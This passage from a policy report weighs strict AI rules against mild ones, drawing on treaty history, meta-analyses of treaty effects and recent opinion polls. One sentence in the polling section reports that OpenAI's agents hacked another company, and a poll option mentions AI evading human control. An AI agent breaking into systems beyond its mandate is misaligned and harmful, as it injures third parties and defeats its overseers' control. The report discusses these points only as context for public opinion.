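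Under the Paris Agreement of 2015, every country must submit a plan, but each chooses its own target and has no legal duty to reach it. These terms attracted nearly every government, including those of China and India. They also let President Obama join without the Senate's approval. The United States left in 2020, returned in 2021 and left again in 2026.

Every year, the UN Environment Programme compares governments' climate pledges with the emissions cuts needed. Mail & Guardian's *UN warns world will exceed 1.5°C global warming target* (2026) gives the latest results. To keep the overshoot beyond 1.5°C of warming as small as the programme thinks possible, the world must cut emissions from 2025 levels by 18 per cent by 2030 and 45 per cent by 2035. If governments kept their latest pledges in full, emissions would fall by only 5 to 8 per cent by 2030 and 11 to 15 per cent by 2035. Current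 policies would lead to 2.8°C of warming by 2100, compared with 2.6°C if governments kept their pledges and made similar efforts afterwards.

These forecasts are still better than those of 2015, when existing policies pointed to 3 or 3.5°C of warming. It is unclear how much the agreement contributed to the improvement. Nation Thailand's *UN warns world failing to curb global warming* (2025) attributes a recent fall in the forecast to the rapid spread of solar panels and electric vehicles in China and Europe. Government policies promoted both, but some governments would have supported them without a treaty. The same article reports that the Biden administration promised to cut American emissions to 61 per cent below their 2005 level by 2035. Emissions were 17 per cent below that level when the Trump administration dropped the target.

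Supporters of the Paris Agreement expected countries' pledges to become stricter every five years. By September 2025, only 60 countries, accounting for 63 per cent of global emissions, had submitted or announced new targets for 2035, according to Mail & Guardian's *Off target* (2025). The Paris Agreement leaves each government to decide whether to tighten its own target, whereas the Montreal Protocol let a large majority of governments tighten the limits for every member. A review date in a mild AI rule would probably achieve little if each company could set its own new standard.

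### Broughel's lesson from Kyoto

In *Rules for Robots*, Broughel uses the Kyoto Protocol to argue against hasty AI rules, including treaties. He works for the Competitive Enterprise Institute, a free-market group, and takes his method from a book it published in 1997 on the costs of Kyoto. He argues that policymakers should first ask whether the danger is scientifically possible, how large it is, and whether policy could avert it at a reasonable cost. They should then choose between prevention through regulation and resilience, which relies on markets to make society rich enough to cope with whatever happens.

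Broughel lists eight combinations of answers. He finds that resilience is the better choice in four of them and that either approach might be better in the other four, so he concludes that resilience should be the default. But the count is weak support for that conclusion, because some combinations are much more likely or more serious than others. In two of the four combinations that favor resilience, Broughel assumes that prevention is infeasible, and in the other two he assumes that human-level AI is either impossible or harmless.

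More surprisingly, Broughel argues that prevention does not clearly win even when the danger is existential and would cost little to avert, although people must survive to benefit from wealth. His reason is that a ban might hold back careful developers and leave the technology to rogue states or criminals. This objection is serious for a ban with few members, but weaker for one that also controls the supply of advanced chips. Broughel accepts that strict oversight can make sense when a disaster is fairly likely and irreversible.

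He also says that the United States roughly met its Kyoto target despite staying out of the treaty. His only source is a blog post, and the claim is wrong. The target was an average of 7 per cent below 1990 levels over five years, and American emissions were above their 1990 level even in 2012, the lowest of those years. They had fallen since 2007, largely because of a recession and cheap natural gas, so emissions can fall without a treaty, but they did not fall nearly as far as Kyoto required.

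Broughel compares today's uncertainty about advanced AI with the uncertainty about global warming in the 1990s. The comparison weakens his case, because he accepts that scientists now agree the planet is warming, and according to the UN's 2026 report, decades of insufficient action have made a large overshoot of 1.5°C unavoidable. The Kyoto Protocol better supports a narrower objection, that a treaty achieves little if it leaves out the countries where most of the growth will happen.

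### The landmine ban

Campaigners and sympathetic governments negotiated the 1997 Mine Ban Treaty outside the UN's disarmament conference, where any member could have blocked it. The United States asked for an exception for Korea, a nine-year delay and a right to withdraw in wartime. The other governments refused, and the United States stayed out, as did Russia and China. Because supporters conceded almost nothing, the treaty completely bans using, making, stockpiling and transferring antipersonnel mines.

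The mine ban treaty seems to have affected some countries that never joined it. More than 50 countries once made antipersonnel mines, and a few of those that stopped, such as Egypt and Israel, are outside the treaty. Human Rights Watch's *Landmines* (2026) lists 15 countries outside the treaty that still make mines or keep the option to do so, but only five appear to be actively producing or developing them. The United States hardly used antipersonnel mines after 1991. But it stopped exporting them in 1992, five years before the treaty, so the treaty cannot explain all of its restraint.

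That restraint was also easy to reverse. The United States sent antipersonnel mines to Ukraine in late 2024, and Common Dreams' *Global Landmine Ban Treaty Faces Greatest Threat in Decades as Casualties Surge* reports that in 2025 the Trump administration lifted earlier limits on their use. Russia has laid mines across Ukraine since 2022, and Boursorama's *Menaces sur le traité d’interdiction des mines antipersonnel* describes this as part of the most extensive contamination in decades.

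In the summer of 2025, Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland, which all border Russia, became the first members to give notice that they were leaving the treaty. The National's *Landmine casualties hit five-year high as refugees return to Syria* (2026) reports that Poland intends to acquire almost 15 million mines and that Finland plans to begin producing a million in 2028. A withdrawal takes effect after six months, but not while the withdrawing country is at war. Ukraine therefore could not lawfully withdraw, and announced in July 2025 that it was suspending the treaty until the war ended. Human Rights Watch's *Landmines* (2025) says that the treaty does not allow this. Ukraine has since made and used mines, dropping some from drones.

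The mine ban treaty still has 162 members, and Lebanon joined recently during a conflict. Mines and other explosive remnants of war killed or injured at least 6,929 people in 2025, the most since 2020 but fewer than the roughly 9,000 recorded in 1999, when the treaty came into force. A ban without the great powers therefore did some good for a quarter of a century, but the members that most feared a great power outside it left. An AI treaty without China might keep its members as long as none of them felt threatened by Chinese systems.

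### Weapons that states could not replace

Emery-Xu and colleagues offer a general reason to doubt that great powers will accept verified limits on AI. They find no clear example of major powers agreeing to restrict the development of a powerful military technology that had no ready substitute. They discuss three treaties that might seem to be exceptions:

- The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 banned weapons that could harm the side using them and that nuclear weapons could more than replace. It had no inspections, and the Soviet Union violated it on a large scale.
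- The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 kept nuclear weapons out of orbit, where the superpowers had little wish to put them. It restricted deployment, not development, and violations would have been easy to see.
- The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972 limited defences that did not yet work well. The United States withdrew once they looked more promising.

Emery-Xu and colleagues also say that great powers have never submitted to monitoring as invasive as the inspections that smaller states accept under the nuclear regime. Their appendix lists two treaties that count against this, but they discuss neither. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987 banned a class of American and Soviet ground-launched missiles. The two countries destroyed nearly 2,700 missiles and stationed inspectors outside each other's factories. The Chemical Weapons Convention brought international inspectors into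 military and industrial sites in every major power. Both treaties fit the narrower claim about substitutes, because the superpowers kept missiles on submarines and aircraft and had more useful weapons than gas.

The Washington Naval Treaty is harder to explain away because it limited capital ships, which Costlow (2022), in *Five Arms Control Lessons for the 100th Anniversary*, describes as the "ultimate symbols of military power" of their day. Cruisers, submarines and aircraft could do some of a battleship's work, but few admirals in 1922 thought they could replace it. The treaty also restricted how powerful each new ship could be, which makes it a fairly close parallel to a limit on the size of AI training runs. However, the powers limited their most important weapon without giving it up, since they kept large battle fleets and roughly preserved their relative strength. They could also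 count each other's battleships without inspectors.

The argument is also hard to test, because after almost any successful arms treaty, someone can point to another weapon that did part of the same job and call it a substitute. Unless we can identify substitutes in advance, no treaty could count against the claim. There have also been few serious attempts to limit a weapon that plainly had no substitute. If each attempt had a one in ten chance of success, five attempts would all fail 59 per cent of the time. Emery-Xu and colleagues themselves say that AI may produce unprecedented political arrangements.

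For AI, much depends on what states would have to give up. Under a ban on superintelligence alone, they would keep their existing models and specialised military systems, which might be good enough as long as no rival cheated. Leaders' beliefs about control also matter. Biological weapons were unattractive partly because they could harm their owners. A leader who thought nobody could control superintelligence would find it unattractive for much the same reason, while one who expected to control it would see a weapon with no substitute.

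### Comparing the nine cases

One might expect holdouts to accept a rule when its supporters soften it. The table compares these five cases with the four in which the main holdouts eventually accepted the rule.

| Rule | Did supporters soften it? | What the main holdouts did |
|---|---|---|
| Slave trade | Not the ban itself | Accepted, mostly under pressure |
| Chemical weapons | Partly | Accepted |
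| Nuclear non-proliferation | No | France and China accepted |
| Ozone | Yes, then tightened it | Accepted |
| Baruch Plan | No | Refused |
| Battleships | Yes | Accepted, but Japan later left |
| Seabed mining | Yes | Mostly accepted, but not the United States |
| Climate | Yes | Mostly accepted, but the United States left twice |
| Landmines | No | Refused |

Supporters refused to soften four of the rules, and the main holdouts still accepted two of them. All five softened rules won over at least some holdouts, but in three cases an important state stayed out or later left. Concessions therefore seem to do more to get states to sign than to keep them in, and even very generous concessions on the seabed were ignored by the American Senate.

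Whether the holdout's situation changed separates the two groups better. The Soviet Union had a new leader when it accepted chemical inspections, France and China joined the non-proliferation treaty after the Cold War, and DuPont came to see a market for substitutes. In 1946 nothing comparable had happened to make the Soviet Union want the Baruch Plan. For Russia's neighbours, the change went the other way, as mines became more valuable to them after 2022. This explanation is partly hindsight, though, because a government that accepts a rule always has some reason to.

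It also matters whether outsiders can undo what members achieve. The ozone treaty restricted trade with countries that stayed out, so refusing to join was expensive. Estonia gave up its landmines while Russia kept making them, and countries with Kyoto targets had to compete with countries that had none. A limit on AI training would leave its members similarly exposed unless they controlled something outsiders needed, such as advanced chips.

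Nine cases are too few to establish any of these explanations. At least four factors are plausible, including whether a substitute exists, and even if each is only a yes or no, they can combine in 16 ways. With more combinations than cases, a pattern could fit all nine by chance.

Whether a rule counts as a success depends on when it is judged. In 1930 the naval treaty looked successful, and governments were extending it. In 1960 the United States had still not accepted the ban on using poison gas, which was then 35 years old. No country had left the landmine ban until 2025. A single Senate vote could change the American position on the seabed.

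The naval treaty shows that great powers can agree to limit their most important weapons, and the seabed rewrite shows that even a large concession can fail to win over the main holdout. But researchers would need to study many more treaties, chosen without regard to how they ended, to estimate how often refused rules succeed.

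## What statistical studies of treaties show

Statistical studies cover many more treaties than the nine cases above, so the patterns they find are less likely to be coincidences. Most examine either whether a treaty changed its members' behavior or what kinds of treaty states join. They cannot show how often states later accept a rule they once refused, because the data include only treaties that governments concluded.

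### The largest review of treaty effects

Governments have concluded more than 250,000 treaties, but researchers have measured the effects of very few. In *International treaties have mostly failed to produce their intended effects*, Hoffman, Baral and colleagues (2022) searched for every quantitative evaluation of a treaty among more than two countries. They found 224 studies and combined the results of the 82 better ones, which gave 199 estimates covering 53 treaties. The studies measured outcomes as different as trade and child labour, so the reviewers converted each result into a Z-statistic, the estimated effect divided by its standard error (a measure of its uncertainty).

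Treaties on trade and finance consistently had their intended effects. Treaties on the environment, human rights, humanitarian crises, maritime issues and security had no measurable effect on average. Poirier and Hoffman, in *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work*, a summary for policymakers, add that many of these treaties may simply lack rigorous studies. The UN Convention on the Rights of the Child, which every UN member except the United States has ratified, had the worst results. Evaluations linked it to worse human rights practices and more child labour. Poirier and Hoffman suggest that repressive governments may sign such treaties for diplomatic credit, expecting few consequences if they break them.

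The method's main weakness is that a Z-statistic mixes the size of an effect with the precision of the estimate. A treaty that cut pollution by 1 per cent, with a standard error of 0.25 points, would score 4, while one that cut it by 20 per cent, with a standard error of 10 points, would score only 2. Trade economists have data on thousands of pairs of countries every year, so they can detect small effects. But a security treaty that prevented one war, or an AI treaty that prevented one catastrophe, might leave almost no trace in the data.

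Later reviews broadly support the finding on trade and finance. Yotov and co-authors (2025) collected 2,547 estimates from 71 papers on the World Trade Organization and its predecessor, the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade. On average, the estimates showed a significant increase in trade, but they depended heavily on how each study was done. Drabek and Iwasaki combined 1,099 estimates from 41 studies of agreements that protect foreign investors, and found that every type of agreement was associated with more foreign investment.

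Hoffman and colleagues compared four ways of holding members to treaties outside trade and finance: enforcement, complaint procedures, oversight and transparency. Only enforcement, such as fines or expulsion, was associated with better results. They had announced the comparison in a published protocol, *International law's effects on health and its social determinants*, so they did not choose it after seeing the results. But governments choose whether to put sanctions in a treaty, and they may agree to them mainly when they already intend to comply. Treaties with sanctions would then do better even if the sanctions had no effect.

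Poirier told Nautilus that treaties with hundreds of countries also appear to have less impact than those with fewer than about five. This is encouraging for frontier AI, where only a few countries matter. But small groups may already be like-minded, as Poirier notes, and the United States and China are not.

### Why high compliance can mislead

In the early 1990s several scholars, including Abram and Antonia Chayes, observed that states mostly obey their treaties although hardly anyone enforces them. They concluded that most breaches come from vague wording or a lack of capacity, and that advice and assistance work better than punishment. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, replied that states may obey because their treaties ask for so little. They give the example of a school orchestra that loses most of its rehearsals and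 still makes few mistakes. The orchestra may have switched to easier music, so its few mistakes don't show that rehearsals are useless.

Downs and colleagues define a treaty's depth as how far it requires states to depart from what they would have done without it. They argue that deeper treaties need more enforcement, and illustrate this with two countries that each charge a 100 per cent tariff. Both gain if both cut their tariffs, but each gains more by cheating while the other cuts. As the agreed cut gets larger, the temptation to cheat grows faster than the benefit of the treaty. If the other country responds to cheating by raising its own tariff again, two periods of retaliation are enough to sustain a 5 per cent cut, but even permanent retaliation cannot sustain a cut of more than about 37 per cent.

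For evidence, they look at American arms control agreements since 1945 and find that many required little. The SALT II treaty of 1979, for example, allowed the superpowers' nuclear arsenals to grow by 50 to 70 per cent. In trade, governments made deeper commitments and also strengthened enforcement. The WTO made permission to retaliate almost automatic.

The most useful case for AI concerns oil tankers. From 1954 to 1978, governments limited how much oil a tanker could discharge at sea, but discharges were three to thirty times the limit or more. Governments then required tankers to carry separate ballast tanks and let ports detain ships that lacked a certificate. A day's detention cost the operator about $20,000, and compliance became almost perfect. The new rule worked better partly because inspectors could see whether a ship had the tanks. A limit on large chip clusters is likewise easier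 to inspect for than a ban on research.

Downs and colleagues chose their cases instead of sampling them, and they have to guess what states would have done without each treaty. They cite economists who thought the Montreal Protocol mostly recorded cuts that polluters were already willing to make. But companies that expect a treaty may act before it exists, as DuPont did when it resumed its search for substitutes, so early cuts are partly an effect of the treaty. Downs and colleagues also admit that the arms treaties of the late Cold War were deep and had little enforcement. They reply that the Soviet system was collapsing, so it is unclear what the Soviet Union would otherwise have built. They accept that changes in technology, prices, ideas and domestic politics have done more for cooperation than enforcement and dispute resolution combined. This agrees with the historical cases in which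 a holdout's situation changed.

### Two hypothetical treaties

Suppose 100 countries each emit 100 units of a pollutant. One treaty would limit each member to 98 units, and another to 60. Countries that stay out or break the rules keep emitting 100.

| | 98-unit treaty | 60-unit treaty |
|---|---|---|
| Members | 100 | 50 |
| Members that comply | 95 | 25 |
| Cut by each complying member | 2 | 40 |
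| Total cut | 190 | 1,000 |

The 60-unit treaty has half as many members as the other treaty, and half of them break it, but it reduces pollution more than five times as much. Comparing only membership and compliance would therefore favor the less effective treaty.

However, these figures assume that the 25 complying countries would otherwise have emitted 100 units each. If they had already planned to cut to 80, the treaty caused only 500 units of the reduction. If they had planned to cut to about 68, it achieves no more than the 98-unit treaty, and if they had planned to cut to 60, it achieves nothing. Polluting factories might also move to the other 75 countries. If each of those countries then emitted 11 more units, the 60-unit treaty would reduce total emissions slightly less than the 98-unit one. We therefore can't judge a treaty's depth from its text alone, because we also need to know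 what countries would have done without it.

### Whether states join treaties they already meant to obey

The best-known dispute over this problem concerns Article VIII of the International Monetary Fund's treaty. Countries that accept it promise not to restrict payments for imports and other current transactions. In data on up to 133 members from 1967 to 1997, signatories had restrictions in 26 per cent of the yearly observations and other countries in 76 per cent. In 2000, the political scientist Beth Simmons adjusted for measurable differences between the two groups and estimated that signing made a country up to 27 percentage points less likely to restrict payments.

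von Stein (2005), in *Do Treaties Constrain or Screen?*, noticed that most of the change came before signing. In the four years or so before countries signed, the share with restrictions fell from 70 to 31 per cent. The Fund encouraged this, because it usually urged governments to remove their restrictions first and sign afterwards. She compares the problem to a drug trial in which sick and healthy people choose for themselves whether to take the drug. A government that believes in open markets is more likely to sign and also more likely to leave payments unrestricted, but nobody can measure that belief directly. When she used a statistical model that allowed for such hidden causes, she concluded that the legal commitment had little effect of its own.

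In *The Constraining Power of International Treaties*, Simmons and Hopkins (2005) replied that a treaty can both screen and constrain. A government may sign because it expects to comply, later be tempted to break its promise, but keep it because it signed. It may also remove restrictions early to be ready to sign, so the treaty causes some of the change that happens before signing.

They also showed that von Stein's correction for hidden causes explained only a small part of the difference between the two estimates. For a country one year after its last restriction, her model estimated the effect of signing at 13 points with the correction and 16 without it. Most of the remaining gap came from how each model treated the time since a country's last restriction. When Simmons and Hopkins instead compared signatories with similar countries that had not signed, they got close to the original 27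 points. But they could match countries only on measured characteristics, which do not include a government's intentions. In their rerun of von Stein's model, the 95 per cent confidence interval around the 13-point estimate ran from about minus 4 to 29 points, so the data were as consistent with no effect as with Simmons's 27.

The same problem affects a finding in the larger review. Studies that measured a treaty's effect from the date of signing found bigger effects than those that measured it from ratification or entry into force. Poirier and Hoffman suggest that negotiating and signing change how governments think. But the pattern would be much the same if governments signed after changing their policy for other reasons.

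### Whether demanding treaties attract fewer members

Gilligan (2004), in *Is There a Broader-Deeper Trade-off in International Multilateral Agreements?*, argues that the trade-off many scholars assume between broad and deep treaties exists only if every member must adopt the same policy. If eleven countries that prefer different limits on pollution vote on a single limit for all of them, the sixth-strictest country's preference wins. If only the five strictest join, the third-strictest country's preference wins, and the limit is tighter.

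The trade-off disappears in his mathematical model, where countries bargain over a separate limit for each member. In one example, four countries would each emit 1 unit without a treaty and a fifth would emit 2, for a total of 6. A treaty among all five cuts the total to about 2.2, even though the fifth country makes the smallest proportional cut. If the other four exclude the fifth, the total is about 3.5, and three of the four cut less than they would if it were included.

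The fifth country would prefer to stay out and benefit from the others' cuts. Gilligan prevents this by assuming that no treaty takes effect until every invited country accepts it, which is unrealistic for most treaties but fairly close to the situation of the United States and China. His result also depends on each country having its own limit. A single ceiling on the size of training runs, shared by all countries, might have to be weaker to attract more of them. Separate ceilings might avoid this, but a lower ceiling for China would invite the objection that the Soviet Union made to the Baruch Plan.

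Bernauer, Kalbhenn and colleagues (2013), in *Is there a “Depth versus Participation” dilemma in international cooperation?*, tested the assumption that more demanding treaties attract fewer countries. They compared the features of 211 global environmental treaties with the number of ratifications each had received by 2006, allowing for the treaty's age and subject. Treaties with specific numerical targets had 30 per cent fewer ratifications. Monitoring and enforcement made no statistically significant difference. Treaties that offered help to developing countries had more than seven times as many ratifications as those that did not.

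A moderate deterrent effect from enforcement provisions remains quite possible, because the 95 per cent interval calculated from the published figures runs from about 22 per cent fewer ratifications to 44 per cent more. Bernauer and colleagues recorded only whether a treaty had enforcement provisions, and they concede that most of these may be nominal. They also point out that negotiators may have weakened treaties beforehand to attract members, or failed to agree on the hardest subjects. Either would make demanding terms appear to deter ratification less than they do. The estimated effect of assistance may be too high, since negotiators tend to offer it in treaties that need developing countries to join.

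Evidence from trade agreements suggests that the trade-off between breadth and depth may depend on timing. In *The breadth-depth trade-off and varieties of preferential trade agreements*, Chacha and Nussipov argue that a large group faces this trade-off when it first negotiates an agreement, because its members want different things, but they expect no such trade-off in follow-up agreements. If AI treaties worked the same way, the first one would be the hardest to make both broad and deep.

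### Applying the results to the two filters

A rule can pass a feasibility filter because it requires only what companies or states already do. Six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, but Anthropic had already admitted outside evaluators on its own. For Anthropic, the accord's depth depends on the further changes it causes, such as more thorough audits or audits that continue when money is short. The number of signatures does not measure those changes, so an organisation that judged its work by that number would tend to choose shallow rules.

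Wide acceptance is also a poor measure of general acceptability. Ratifications show only what governments have agreed to. The Convention on the Rights of the Child, for example, is meant to protect children, but they did not ratify it. Similarly, a company can sign a mild AI rule without the consent of the people its systems put at risk.

Supporters of strict rules can make the opposite mistake of judging a rule's usefulness by the severity of its wording. *A Deepening/Widening Tradeoff?*, a paper on the world trade system, distinguishes the depth members promise in a text from the depth of their actual conduct. If the strict rule gets 100 units of usefulness and the mild rule 10, those scores should reflect conduct. The strict rule's score should fall if many developers would evade it, or if most would have held back unsafe systems anyway. Breadth can also make up for a lack of depth. In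 the model in *A dynamic analysis of international environmental agreements under partial cooperation*, broad, shallow agreements leave countries better off than narrow, deep ones.

The studies provide little support for dropping enforcement to attract signatures. Enforcement is the only feature associated with better results outside trade and finance, and there is no clear evidence that it reduces membership. Offering countries something in return for joining looks more promising, at least for smaller countries, which might accept limits on training in exchange for access to advanced models. Aid is unlikely to sway the United States or China.

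All of this evidence concerns promises between governments. If transparency provisions do little in treaties, there is reason to doubt an international version of the mild rule. The evidence applies less to a national version, because a legislature can fine a company that fails to report.

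## What surveys and experiments show about acceptance

Treaty records cover rules that governments have already agreed to, but deciding whether to drop a proposed AI rule requires judging what people would accept in future. Surveys are one way to check that judgement. Most surveys on frontier AI are polls of the American public. Large majorities favour binding safety rules and slower development, but support for a ban depends heavily on which alternatives the pollster offers.

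### Testing, slowing down and bans

In June, the AI Policy Institute, a think tank, surveyed 1,007 likely voters online for *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), one of the most detailed recent polls. Seventy-one per cent supported mandatory safety testing before release, and 13 per cent opposed it. Voters preferred required government review of the most capable models to voluntary review by 65 per cent to 22, and government-led standards to company-led ones by 62 to 24.

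The institute also asked about stricter limits in three ways.

| Question | Share choosing the limit |
|---|---|
| Ban systems more powerful than today's, or set mandatory standards? | 21% |
| Ban them until research proves them safe, or have no regulation? | 63% |
| Agree or disagree: companies should not build AI smarter than humans until they can show they control it | 82% |

The three limits are fairly similar, so most of the variation probably comes from the questions. People tend to agree with a statement that mentions no drawbacks or alternatives. In the first question, the standards included guardrails to prevent AI from helping to make biological weapons or evading human control. A voter who believed that standards could do this would have little reason to want a ban, but supporters of a ban deny that standards can.

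A parallel poll question about local data centres gives some evidence that a milder rule can crowd out support for a stricter one. A ban had the support of 57 per cent of voters when the alternative was a data centre with no AI rules, but 38 per cent when the alternative came with safety rules and help for displaced workers. The milder option therefore reduced support for the ban by a third, though poll answers are only a rough guide to what would happen in a legislature.

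Polls have found opposition to superintelligence since at least 2023. Vox's *AI that's smarter than humans?* reported a poll that year of 1,118 Americans, also for the AI Policy Institute, in which 63 per cent of voters said regulation should aim to prevent it. *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week* (Mousicos, 2026) reported that in October 2026 more than half of voters opposed companies building it. The Future of Life Institute (2025), which campaigns for limits on advanced AI, found that just under two-thirds of adults wanted an immediate pause on advanced AI until developers proved it safe, and nearly three-quarters supported slow, heavily regulated development. At least a third must have supported both, so support for a pause does not show that people prefer it to other policies.

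When polls offer several speeds, more people want AI to slow down than to stop. In September 2026, the Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) gave Americans four options. Thirty per cent wanted companies to stop developing powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety, 47 per cent wanted them to slow down, 14 per cent chose the present pace and 5 per cent chose a faster one. The same month, a YouGov survey of 2,051 adults for CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) found that very few wanted to stop AI completely. The two results are compatible, because the word "until" in Quinnipiac's option makes the halt sound temporary.

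Other polls from that autumn had broadly similar results. The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough* describes a Reuters/Ipsos survey of 1,277 adults in which 55 per cent called slowing AI development a good thing and 13 per cent a bad thing. The rest were unsure or did not answer. The Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026) reports that 64 per cent of adults in an AP-NORC poll thought AI was developing too fast, including about three-quarters of Democrats and half of Republicans.

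These polls followed a summer in which OpenAI's agents hacked another company and industry leaders called for a slowdown, so some of the concern may fade. But in February and March, the Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) had already found that 65 per cent of Americans said there was too little regulation of AI. The figure was 68 per cent in June and July, a rise small enough to be sampling error.

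### When the question names a cost

Support for safety rules barely falls when people are told the rules would slow AI development. In the Quinnipiac poll, 86 per cent supported making companies meet independent safety standards even if this slowed AI down. Gallup found in 2025 that about 80 per cent would keep rules on safety and data security even if AI developed more slowly, while 9 per cent put speed first.

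Public support for regulation is less certain when it could mean falling behind other countries. Respondents to the Reuters/Ipsos poll put safe and responsible development ahead of staying in the lead by 73 per cent to 23, but few people would say they wanted irresponsible development. The tradeoff was stated more directly in Change Research's *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* (2026), a survey of 1,741 registered voters, and most still preferred regulation. But in a Politico poll reported in Goddard's *China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations* (2026), 63 per cent of respondents saw a real possibility that AI could destroy humanity, yet they were split on whether it was acceptable to slow down and perhaps fall behind.

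Many people seem to want both safety and a lead over China in AI. Sixty-nine per cent of Quinnipiac's respondents thought it important to keep competing with China, and most of CBS's thought the United States must develop AI faster than China. Someone who wants both safety and a lead might support the strict rule if Chinese developers faced it too, and oppose it otherwise.

Polls on international agreements vary even more with wording. In May 2026, Fox News (2026) asked 1,002 registered voters whether the United States should coordinate AI regulation with other countries or act independently, and 51 per cent chose coordination. Four months later, YouGov polled 1,000 registered voters for NTI and ReThink Media, a group that helps advocacy organisations with publicity. Yu Donghui's *民意反差* (2026) reports that 85 per cent preferred working with China to reduce AI risks over winning the AI race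 as soon as possible. Many voters value the independence that Fox News offered as the alternative, whereas the alternative in the YouGov poll sounds reckless. NTI also has an interest in the answer because it works on weapons threats. Neither question described a treaty, so the results are weak evidence of how voters would react to foreign inspectors in American data centres.

The drawbacks in these questions are mostly slower AI development and a lost lead. Many people expect AI to produce medical breakthroughs, so a question about delaying a treatment might well reduce support for the strict rule.

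### Public opinion in China and elsewhere

Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, compared responses from 14,239 people in seven countries, including China and the United States. In December 2025 they showed participants pairs of hypothetical regulations and asked which they preferred. The regulations varied in whether they favoured safety or innovation, put government or companies in charge, and applied nationally or internationally. Because the features varied independently, the researchers could estimate how much each one affected people's choices.

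Across the seven countries, people chose safety-first regulations 12 percentage points more often than innovation-first ones. They also preferred government to company control and international to national rules, but these gaps were only about 3 points. Respondents in Brazil, Germany, India, South Africa and Britain favoured international rules, while Chinese respondents preferred national ones and Americans had no clear preference. International rules therefore lack a clear public preference in China and the United States, the two countries that matter most for a frontier treaty.

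Chinese respondents were among the strongest supporters of regulating AI in general. They also leaned towards safety over innovation, but the difference was not statistically significant. They may have been careful about what they told a survey company, and their preference for national, government-run regulation resembles official policy. The experiment also covered AI in workplaces, policing and warfare, so it cannot show whether people in any of these countries would accept limits on training frontier systems.

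### Officials, researchers and company staff

Lundgren and Tallberg found that people with high incomes, high education and professional or managerial jobs preferred safety over innovation less strongly than others did. The officials and executives who draft and sign AI rules mostly come from this group, so a poll of the general public may overstate their willingness to adopt strict rules.

In 2023, Schuett and colleagues published an early survey of specialists from AI companies, universities and civil society. Of the 51 who replied, 98 per cent agreed that the companies should have outsiders audit their models. However, it is easier to agree that companies should arrange such audits than to agree to a law requiring them.

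*Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (2025) reports surveys from 2022 and 2023. Sixty-four per cent of local policymakers agreed that government should regulate AI, and 16 per cent disagreed. Seventy-two per cent backed regulation to ensure that AI systems in use were safe, robust and fair, but 58 per cent opposed a universal basic income. Local officials have little say over frontier AI, however, and their answers predate most current proposals.

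AI researchers seem warier of restrictions than the public is. *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025) asked both groups about AI that could have experiences of its own, such as pain. Sixty-six per cent of researchers opposed a government ban on such systems, compared with 41 per cent of the public. Researchers split 41 to 40 on immediate regulation, which 66 per cent of the public supported. Researchers might answer differently about systems that could kill people, because that danger is a stronger reason for a ban.

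Staff at the leading companies have expressed their views mostly through petitions. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that more than 1,200 employees signed "Pacing the Frontier", a petition urging Washington to back an international framework that could slow AI development. A petition records only those who agree, so it doesn't show what share of staff would accept the strict rule. According to Fortune (2026), the signatories ask for ways to verify a slowdown and hold every company to the same rules at the same time. Some of them might therefore still oppose a limit that bound only their own employer.

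### Misjudging what other people support

People who filter proposals by acceptance may be wrong about what others accept. The best evidence comes from climate policy. Sparkman, Geiger and Weber (2022), in *Americans experience a false social reality by underestimating popular climate policy support*, asked 6,119 Americans to estimate what percentage of Americans supported each of four policies, including a carbon tax and the Green New Deal. Actual support ranged from 66 to 80 per cent, but the average guesses were between 37 and 43 per cent.

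The true figures came from polls that used the same survey company and policy descriptions, so a description that made a policy sound more attractive than it was should have raised the guesses as well as the measured support. Between 79 and 88 per cent of people guessed too low on each question. Some may not have known, since many answers clustered around 50 per cent, but that would not explain averages well below half. Republicans guessed lower than Democrats, but both underestimated support.

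Politicians' staff can make the same mistake. Sparkman and colleagues cite research finding that many congressional staffers underestimated support for limits on carbon pollution among people in their own district. A legislator who relied on such staff might drop a popular bill in the mistaken belief that voters opposed it.

No published study seems to have asked people to estimate public support for AI rules and then compared their guesses with polls. Sparkman and colleagues note that people's impressions of public opinion tend to lag behind changes in it, particularly when policy has not yet changed. This may be happening with American views on AI in 2026, in which case people may underestimate support for rules. But people also tend to overestimate how many others share their opinions, so campaigners for a ban could overestimate support for one.

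The Future of Life Institute found that only 5 per cent of Americans wanted advanced AI developed as quickly as possible, while about half expected quick development with minimal safeguards. That expectation is about what companies and governments will do, so it doesn't show that people misjudge public opinion. Someone could expect quick development while knowing that most people don't want it.

The same distinction matters for the experts Elmore describes in *Overton window shift amnesia*. She recalls that when she began organising the campaign group PauseAI US, AI safety experts in Berkeley told her a pause was nearly impossible, both technically and politically. Three years later, she thinks the idea is quickly becoming respectable. The experts may have underestimated how fast opinion could move. But they may have judged public opinion correctly at the time, because a government can refuse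 something that most voters want.

### The dispute over the Overton window

Even if the strict rule has more support than people think, demanding it could still hurt the mild rule's chances. Trevor Levin, whose case for small wins came up earlier, argued in an online forum that the metaphor of the Overton window misleads advocates. Trying to open a real window rarely closes it, but an extreme proposal might narrow the range of acceptable policies. He also said he knew of little systematic evidence on either side and asked readers for some.

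His critics made several replies:

- Congress passes few bills, and those it passes tend to be large, so advocates should ask for more. But the same critic mentioned that legislators add many small proposals to bills that must pass, which seems to favour modest requests.
- A high opening demand may act as an anchor, pulling people's sense of a reasonable outcome towards it. Psychologists have often found this effect with numbers, but a ban on training differs from the mild rule in kind, so the comparison is loose.
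- Some legislators may privately favour strict rules and hide it. Someone who says so openly could then encourage others to speak up.
- Opponents will call almost any regulation extreme, so moderation may gain little. Levin answered that anyone can say this about any opponent.

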